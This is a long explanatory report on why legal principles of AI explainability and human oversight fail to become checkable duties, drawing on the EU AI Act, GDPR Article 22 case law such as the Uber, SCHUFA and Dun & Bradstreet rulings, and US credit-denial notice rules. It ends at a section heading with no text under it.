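# Why statutory AI principles often fail to become operational requirements

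## From a principle in a statute to a duty that can be checked

A statutory AI principle is a broad aim written into law, for example that people must be able to understand an AI system's decisions or that humans must effectively oversee it. It does not specify which actions would satisfy it. An operational requirement is a duty specific enough that an outsider, such as an inspector or a judge, can tell from evidence whether a company or public office has met it. Legislatures in Europe, North America and Asia have passed many AI principles, but a good number have changed little in practice, often because nobody had settled what a company had to do or how anyone would know it had done it.

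The principles of explainability and human oversight recur across these laws. European data protection law has dealt with some automated decisions since the 1990s, but the two took shape as general principles for AI in voluntary statements of 2019. The first, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), came out on 8 April and was written by an expert group the Commission had appointed. Its seven requirements include "human agency and oversight" and transparency, which covers explaining a system's decisions in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation. The group also drew up a list of questions to go with the requirements, tested it with volunteers in the second half of 2019, and released the final version in July 2020 as a checklist. This gave developers a way to act on the principles, but they used it to assess their own work.

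Six weeks after the guidelines, on 22 May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under the Recommendation, those who build or run AI systems should give people enough information to understand an outcome and to challenge it. On human control, the 2019 text mentioned only safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In May 2024 the OECD changed that phrase to "human agency and oversight" and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The same revision loosened the passage on explanation, which now applies "where feasible and useful".

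Neither document was legally binding, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 was, at least on paper. *Recital 27*, in the Act's preamble, recalls the expert group's seven principles, describes them as non-binding, and distinguishes them from the Act's legal requirements. One such requirement, *Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text, is that providers design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. A high-risk system is one that the Act subjects to its strictest product duties because of its use, for example in hiring or credit. *Article 86*, also in the Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, when a decision that relies on such a system seriously affects them. The principles had gained legal force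 and some detail, but each could still be interpreted in several ways.

### What explanation and oversight can mean

Explainability is the ability to give the reasons for an AI system's output in a form its audience can use. The reasons may concern the whole system or a single decision. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) illustrates the difference with credit scoring. Before a lender decides, it can tell an applicant how the system works in general: what types of data it uses, what the score is for and how a low score might raise her interest rate. The lender normally has to wait until after the decision to tell her what score she got, which facts about her counted and how much weight each carried. Very simple models are an exception, because an applicant can add up her own score before she applies if the lender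 publishes its full points table.

Computer scientists call an explanation of the whole model global and an explanation of one output local (*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, 2026). Article 86 is plainly about the individual decision. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements, but "role" is open to interpretation. According to *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations*, it presumably includes why the system produced that output for that person. A lender could read it much more narrowly and tell applicants only that software scored them and a clerk then decided.

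Technical methods alone do not close this gap. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input mattered to a particular output without examining the model's internal workings. As *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) points out, their results depend on which cases are chosen for comparison and on assumptions, such as that inputs are independent of each other. Two analysts who explain the same loan refusal with different settings can therefore name different main reasons, both in good faith. The deployer who owes the explanation may also know little about a model that another company built. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes addressing this with a card that shows deployers, in accessible terms, how to understand explanations of individual outputs.

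Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. This covers several different jobs. A person may approve each output before it takes effect, or watch a system that runs by itself and step in when something looks wrong. Some people can only stop the system, using the "stop" button described in Article 14.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these jobs by whether the process can produce a decision without the human. If it cannot, the human is "in the loop"; if it can, the human is "on the loop". A computer that acts once a person approves has a human in the loop, while one that acts unless a person objects in time has a human on the loop, even though the two may look almost alike on a screen. A person on the loop who watches live can correct the current case, while one who reads the week's logs can only improve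 later ones. An emergency brake in a self-driving car acts too fast for a person to intervene, but people can still set its sensitivity in advance.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each arrangement. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. (A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.) Monitoring saves labour but relies on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall performance works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late.

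Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing, so a law that requires only human participation is easy to satisfy with a button. On their reading, Article 14 requires more, because the word "effectively" means that the person must have the preparation and the power to intervene. That seems right, but an inspector will find it much harder to establish whether oversight is effective than whether a button exists, and Baum and Laux concede that no ground truth exists for "safe enough".

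### Rules and standards

Lawmakers who write "effectively" into a statute postpone a decision about what the law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of legal command by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, before anyone acts. A judge or official decides the content of a standard, such as "drive safely", afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did.

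In Kaplow's account, a rule usually takes more effort to create, since somebody has to determine the right number, while a standard takes more effort to use, because each driver must guess what it demands and each court must work it out again. People also tend to follow a rule more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. But rules fit some cases badly. The 50 km/h limit catches a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 45 on ice.

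*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A speed limit is a very simple rule, while a court that weighs the weather, the traffic and the state of the tyres is applying a highly detailed standard. A statute's length therefore doesn't determine whether it is vague or whether compliance can be checked. "Drive safely" works fairly well as law where police and courts have spent decades deciding what counts as careless driving, but Article 14 has no such body of decisions behind it.

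(The technical standards that European bodies write for AI products are something else again. Despite the name they sit closer to rules in Kaplow's sense, since their authors supply the content in advance.)

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the same trade-off to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Specific rules give those companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and would start near the principles end, provided that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. This condition is important because each company is left to decide what a principle means unless there is an informed regulator who can turn it into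 requirements case by case.

### Six elements of an operational requirement

Whether the content comes early or late, a duty that an outsider can check has to answer six questions:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. When does it apply?
3. What act does it require?
4. Which test decides whether the act was good enough?
5. What evidence shows that it took place and passed the test?
6. Who enforces it, and with what consequence?

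The table compares an invented but typical sentence, "AI systems shall be subject to human oversight," with the six elements. It also gives an invented example of how each element could be supplied for a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications.

| Element | "AI systems shall be subject to human oversight" | A version for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Missing. It could be the developer, the bank or the clerk | The bank that uses the system |
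| When it applies | Missing | Before any refusal reaches the applicant |
| Required act | A label only. Approving, monitoring or holding a stop button would all fit | A loan officer reads the file and confirms or reverses the refusal |
| Test | Missing | Officers catch at least nine in ten of the wrong refusals that the bank plants among the real ones |
| Evidence | Missing | A log of every review and the results on planted cases, which the bank keeps for three years |
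| Enforcement and consequence | Missing | The banking supervisor inspects yearly and can suspend the system |

The sentence supplies part of one of the six elements. Its grammatical subject is software, which nobody can fine. A company could comply by naming an employee in a policy document, and an inspector who thought this inadequate would have no text to cite.

Real statutes usually do better than that. Article 14 places the design duty on the provider and lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), interpret its output, override it and stop it. The test for compliance is weak, because the provider need enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". One paragraph of the article sets a much more precise duty, which an inspector can easily check. Where a system identifies people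 at a distance, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

However, two signatures do not prove that two people looked at the case. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments that measure how well overseers perform. A checklist takes few resources but detects mainly that an oversight arrangement exists. The experiments could show whether the arrangement works, but they take a lot of resources. The planted refusals in the bank example are among the more resource-intensive tests, so a legislature that wants them should expect objections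 about cost.

### Box-ticking and other ways to fail

Box-ticking means producing the documents or taking the steps that a duty requires without achieving the protection it was meant to give. Sociologists of law study a similar practice called symbolic compliance. In the bank example, a loan officer who confirms 400 refusals a day without reading them is box-ticking, even though the log is complete. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how the law itself can encourage box-ticking by exempting systems in which a human plays a part, which gives companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" and say no more about what that human does.

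Unlike box-ticking, open non-compliance shows in the records, because the bank has no loan officer and no log. The supervisor has to find this out and penalise it. A better test would not help, because the bank never attempted the old one. More inspections of the same paperwork would not fix box-ticking, because that paperwork is already in order.

Legislators may also repeal or postpone a duty before it takes effect. The bank then breaks no law by doing nothing, and its conduct is weak evidence of how well the duty would have worked. Article 14 has been postponed. According to *Article 14*, in an annotated edition of the AI Act, it will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

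It takes care to tell these failures apart, especially to identify box-ticking. If the bank's officers confirm 99 per cent of refusals, they may be confirming them without checking, or the system may be right 99 per cent of the time. The log looks the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the log, such as the planted errors, a second review by people who have not seen the system's answer, or a court case that reveals what the officers actually do.

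Evidence of that sort exists for only some laws. This report therefore uses eight well-documented cases, ranging from European data protection law to the newest duties on developers of the most capable models. The cases can show how duties fail, and in a few instances how one came to work, but not how often either happens, because a duty that companies quietly obey or ignore seldom leaves much of a record.

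## Explanation and human review under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, made explanation and human review binding rights well before the AI Act. Since May 2018, Article 22 has restricted decisions made solely by machines, and Article 15(1)(h) has let people ask how such decisions work. For the first five years or so, it was largely unclear what either article required of companies. Courts have since settled much of this, mostly because a few rejected customers and dismissed drivers pursued lawsuits.

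### Who can use the two articles

Article 22 protects individuals against "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the Regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

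A person uses Article 15(1)(h) by writing to the controller. She doesn't need a lawyer and normally pays nothing. The controller has a month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. It must tell her whether it makes decisions covered by Article 22 and, if so, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. If she gets no answer, or a useless one, she can go to court or complain to the national data protection authority, which can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

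The GDPR does far better on the six elements than "AI systems shall be subject to human oversight". It names the party it binds, sets a deadline and gives an enforcer real powers. The trigger ("solely") and the required act ("meaningful") are still unclear, because both words can mean several things.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, told computer scientists that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it did not, at least for individual decisions. The GDPR mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding by itself. The binding list of safeguards in Article 22 does not include explanation. They also noted that the phrase "logic involved"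 appears in Articles 13 and 14, which apply before a company has made any decision and so can only require a general description of the system. They interpreted the same words in Article 15 the same way.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued from the purpose of the information that it must make sense to the person who receives it, who is seldom a programmer, and help that person use their other rights. A loan applicant who knows only that the lender uses "statistical methods" cannot contest a refusal, because she doesn't know what to challenge.

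Both readings were defensible, so a company could choose the cheaper one. *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020) examined what happened when customers of seven Swedish insurers, which together held 90 to 95 per cent of the home insurance market, asked how their premiums were set. Some insurers listed factors, others gave examples or described the logic, and at least three replies probably came too late to satisfy the GDPR. *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 26 insurers in five countries and again found omissions. It suggested that differences between the GDPR's language versions might be partly responsible.

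These are small samples of volunteers in one industry. A home insurance premium also may not affect anyone significantly enough to fall under Article 22, so an insurer that replied with little detail was not necessarily breaking the law. Still, customers who made much the same request under the same article received very different replies.

### How one word let companies out

Both rights depend on the word "solely". Suppose a lender's software refuses 400 applications a day. If the refusals go out automatically, the lender must qualify for one of the three exceptions and give applicants an explanation on request. If it hires a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal, it can argue that no decision was solely automated. The prohibition would then not apply, and arguably neither would the right to an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) refers back to Article 22. A law meant to ensure human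 involvement therefore gave companies a reason to add human review that had no effect on decisions. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern.

In joint guidelines revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities stated that human review had to be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidelines do not bind courts, and to rely on them, an authority had to find out what the reviewer was doing.

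Judges in Amsterdam ruled on automated decisions in a set of cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one case concerned four drivers whom Uber had dismissed, three in Britain and one in Portugal, and two others concerned access to data. In 2021 the lower court ruled for the drivers on some of Ola's automated decisions. The UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported that their lawyer believed it was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. On the dismissals, however, the lower court accepted Uber's argument that its staff had reviewed what the software flagged.

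The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. It concluded that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023) and that Uber's decisions were therefore solely automated. The Fountain Court note is by Jacob Turner, a barrister who had assisted the drivers' lawyer, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, from the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same account. *Uber judgment*, from the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, draws the lesson that a reviewer must be able to change the decision. Three of the four drivers won on their requests for information. The fourth lost because the evidence did not show that Uber had wrongly rejected his request, so the court was judging each case rather than Uber's general policy.

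In the Ola case, the drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists fraud scores, ride allocation, pricing and driver ratings among the decisions that the judges treated as automated across the cases. Many of a platform's everyday decisions about its drivers could therefore fall under Article 22.

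The drivers who won in court did not immediately get an explanation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), an Amsterdam court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied. It ordered Uber to pay two dismissed drivers €584,000, equivalent to 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day, plus €4,000 for each further day.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Amsterdam rulings are not binding outside the Netherlands. Eight months after those rulings, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds every national court, gave its first ruling on Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

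SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender could not have helped her much either, since lenders generally don't know the factors or their weights. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a scholarly note on the ruling, points out that a bank employee made the final decision.

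The Court considered three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court found the concept broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The third condition was the effect on OQ, and the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

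SCHUFA makes it much harder for a bank to avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to a clerk's involvement. The Amsterdam judges had to examine what reviewers did, which is laborious. After SCHUFA, a court can ask how closely outcomes follow scores, and a lender's own records should show that. Whether clerks nearly always follow the software because they are careless or because it is good hardly matters here, since the bank relies strongly on the score in both cases.

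The CJEU did not specify how often a bank must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it. "Almost all cases" is enough, but it is unclear whether a bank that departs from the score in a third of cases also qualifies. The ruling also left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. That depended on whether a provision of German data protection law could serve as the authorisation Article 22 requires, which the CJEU left to the German court.

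### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrets, and a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. Its only explanation to CK had been a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

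The judgment became final, and Dun & Bradstreet sent CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so because it thought the company had already done enough. When CK sued again, the Vienna administrative court noticed that the score she had received indicated very good credit, although the real assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The company had apparently explained a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract.

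The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what a proper answer would include. The expert said the company should give CK the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also supply a list of the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this.

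In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. This ended the 2017 dispute over whether such a right exists. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It used recital 71, which is not binding, to interpret a binding article. The Court also noted that some language versions of "meaningful" stress usefulness and others importance or relevance. It concluded that these meanings complement each other, so a company cannot pick the most convenient one.

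The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because an ordinary reader could not follow either. The company must explain the decision even if the system is complicated. The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had missed one payment instead of three.

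The company can no longer decide for itself whether a trade secret justifies withholding an explanation. If it thinks that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she sees. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

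Together the two judgments change what a refused applicant can demand:

| | What companies did before | What they must do now |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains the score | SCHUFA pointed to the lender, which generally lacks the information | The credit agency explains, if the lender draws strongly on its score |
| Data used | SCHUFA withheld the factors | Tell her which of her personal data the system used |
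| Route to the result | SCHUFA gave a broad outline; Dun & Bradstreet said "equal weighting" | Describe the procedure and principles actually applied |
| Formula | Kept secret | Need not normally disclose it in full, and cannot send it in place of an explanation |
| Trade secrets | Cited them and refused | Submit the material to an authority or court, which decides |

The applicant still gets less information than the Vienna expert wanted her to have. The CJEU did not adopt the list, and if checking accuracy requires other people's scores, those go to the authority or court. She may never see them, so she could receive a clear explanation and be unable to tell whether it is true.

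### Britain rewrites the test, and the EU considers it

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with four new articles that came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

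The statute now makes explicit what the Amsterdam judges had to infer, so having a clerk who only clicks a button should no longer help a British lender. But the same Act loosened the restriction on automated decisions. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate it, as long as the company informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Meaningful" is also still a standard in Kaplow's sense. The Act does not state how long a reviewer must spend on a file or what records would prove it, so the regulator, through guidance, or eventually a judge will have to decide.

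The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also avoids the difficulty, because it applies whether or not a person was involved in the decision.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even where a human could take the same decision. This would remove an uncertainty for lenders, since a clerk could in principle handle almost any loan. EDRi objects that automation could become the default in hiring and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

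National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, deleted the rewrite of Article 22 in their first draft in early 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their formal position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the position's main changes without mentioning Article 22, so it is not certain that the deletion survived. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. As of December 2026, the old Article 22 is therefore still the law, as interpreted by the CJEU.

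The package's limit on access requests may matter as much to people like the Uber drivers. The Council's first draft kept a clause that would let a controller refuse a request if it could demonstrate an "abusive intention". The drivers had used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and an employer might well call that abuse. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. EDRi wants the clause rejected or, failing that, a guarantee that nobody has to justify a request.

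### Whether the open wording was worth its cost

The strongest case for open wording is the term "decision", which the legislature left undefined. This allowed the CJEU to extend it to an arrangement that would otherwise have circumvented the law. A more precise law, written in 2016, might well have defined a decision as the act of the organisation that signs the contract. That definition would have been easy to check, but it would have permanently excluded credit agencies. The open wording should also help with systems that nobody had in mind in 2016.

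The defence is much weaker for "solely" and "meaningful information", because the difficulty was foreseeable. The legislature did not need to know about later technology to see that a clerk might approve a decision without reading it, and by February 2018 the authorities had already written a workable test for human involvement. If the legislature had put "authority and competence to change the decision" into Article 22, the Amsterdam judges would still have had to examine Uber's reviews, but Uber would have known from the start what it had to show.

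OQ complained in October 2018, but the CJEU did not rule until December 2023. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, then waited until February 2025 to learn what it entitled her to, and even then her case had to go back to the court in Vienna. Meanwhile, credit agencies went on scoring people under whichever reading of the law they preferred. In Kaplow's terms, a standard makes sense when the situations it covers are rare or varied. Credit scoring is neither, so settling the law's requirements once, in advance, would have been cheaper.

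Authorities could have relieved individuals of the burden of enforcement. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so authorities did not need to wait for a complaint. Yet the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce a judgment CK had already won. Few people would go to court for six years over a €10 phone contract, so companies can usually count on not being challenged that far.

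## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons, whether a clerk, a points table or an AI model made the decision. The letter that does this is called an adverse action notice. Congress added the duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, roughly two decades before European law dealt with automated decisions. It is probably the oldest duty to explain such decisions that still operates on a large scale, and applicants can find out what it entitles them to without suing.

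### What the letter must contain

The details are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A letter refusing credit must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally.

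The reasons a lender gives an applicant must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Under Regulation B, the lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. In its official interpretation, the CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe what the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short.

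The interpretation also covers decisions that combine software and people, which caused so much trouble under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused her, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score was borderline and an employee then refused her, they must come from both. A lender therefore cannot avoid giving reasons by having an employee confirm the software's decision.

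Lenders can also copy a sample form. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains ten, four of which notify applicants of a refusal or other adverse action. The checklist of reasons has 23 entries and a space for any other, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A small lender without a legal department can therefore comply cheaply, as long as it checks or writes in the true reason.

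A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relies on a consumer report, such as a credit agency's file. The lender must then name the company that supplied the report, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries. European applicants got comparable information only after the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings. The American duty also applies to landlords, employers and insurers who use such reports. But a list of what lowered the agency's score does not satisfy ECOA, because the lender may have refused the loan for another reason.

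### From a scorecard to a letter

A scorecard is a table of the points a lender gives for facts about an applicant. The lender adds up the points to get a score. Suppose a lender's average applicant scores 683 and the pass mark is 620. One applicant is average in every respect but four, which together lower her score by 85 points. She scores 598, so the lender refuses her.

| Factor | Points below average | Wording the letter could use | Her score if she had been average on this factor |
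|---|---|---|---|
| High card balances | 40 | "Card balances" | 638, a pass |
| Late payments | 25 | "Late payments" | 623, a pass |
| Short credit history | 15 | "Length of credit history" | 613, a fail |
| Recent applications for credit | 5 | "Recent applications for credit" | 603, a fail |

The letter would list card balances, late payments and probably the length of her credit history. The lender could add the recent applications and still give no more than four reasons, though a factor that lost her 5 points out of 85 is hardly a principal one.

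ECOA does not require the letter to include the figures in the table. She would not learn that she missed the pass mark by 22 points, or that average card balances alone would have been enough to get her the loan. The letter also does not have to state how far her balances would need to fall.

The table compares her with all applicants, which is one of two methods that the official interpretation describes. The other method compares her with people who only just passed. Those people might also have high balances and late payments, but longer histories. Suppose they average 625 points and outscore her by 12 points on history, 8 on balances, 5 on late payments and 2 on recent applications. A lender that gives two reasons would then name history and balances instead of balances and late payments. Regulation B allows either method, so two lenders with the same scorecard could give her different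 reasons.

### Why machine learning makes the reasons harder to find

In a scorecard, each factor has its own points. In a machine-learning model, which learns patterns from past loans, a factor's effect may depend on the others. Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk for late payments, and another 30 only if an applicant has both high card balances and a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems gets 50 points.

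One way to find the reasons is to remove each problem in turn and see how far the risk falls. Removing either the high balances or the short history lowers it by 30 points, and removing the late payments lowers it by 20, so late payments rank last. SHAP, one of the popular explanation methods described earlier, averages each problem's effect over every order in which the three could be added. It splits the 30 points shared by balances and history evenly, giving 15 to each and 20 to late payments, so late payments rank first.

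Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and the term "principal reason" does not specify which one a lender should use. The CFPB could settle this by prescribing a method or a short list of methods, much as the official interpretation does for scorecards. Until it does, a lender can choose whichever method produces the reasons most convenient for it.

Explanations of real models may also be inaccurate. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says in a note that explanation methods applied after the decision only approximate the model. It adds that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

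An accurate reason may still be of little use to the applicant. She can only wait if the letter cites the length of her credit history, and she cannot change the default rate at the college she attended. In the example above, she could remove 30 points of risk by paying down her cards, but she would not learn this from a letter that gave only "late payments" as the reason. In Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's top court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which would help her more.

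### The nearest reason on the list

The sample form simplified compliance but also made box-ticking easy. A lender whose model uses unusual data can tick whichever of the 23 reasons comes closest, and the letter will look complete. This was never lawful under the form's instructions. *Appendix C to Part 202*, in a 2008 edition from when the Federal Reserve was in charge of Regulation B, already warned that checking the closest factor does not satisfy the rule.

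The CFPB addressed AI in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In the 2022 circular, it concluded that ECOA does not permit a lender to use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. On this reading, the duty to explain limits which models a lender may use.

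The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that if the true reason for a refusal is not on the checklist, the lender must change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in. The circular also gives examples of reasons that are too vague. A lender that refuses someone because of her profession would probably break the law by writing "insufficient projected income". If it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers shopped at pawn shops and night clubs.

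The law firm Covington argued in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the circular conflicted with the law, created uncertainty and had been issued without public input. The charge of conflict looks weak on the checklist, since lenders had already been barred from ticking the closest reason for at least 15 years. It is stronger on how specific a reason must be. Regulation B lets a lender write just "length of residence", so how much detail "specific" requires about someone's shopping is open to argument.

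The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it would keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was also reducing enforcement to what statutes require, partly because other federal and state bodies enforce many of the same laws. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but in the meantime the CFPB would make it a low priority to pursue companies that departed from the guidance.

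The legal duty did not change, because the circulars had only interpreted it. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B, and the warning about the closest factor is in the regulation's appendix. Lenders lost the worked examples and a clear sign that the main federal regulator would look at the letters.

The CFPB has since made other changes that affect how useful the letters are as evidence. In April 2026 it amended Regulation B to state that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others without intent to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). A second rule, issued in May, removed the reasons for denial from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Law360's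 *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB will also stop publishing consumers' own accounts in its complaint database. Researchers and journalists will therefore find it harder to notice when a lender keeps giving the same implausible reason.

### Earnest and its drop-down menu

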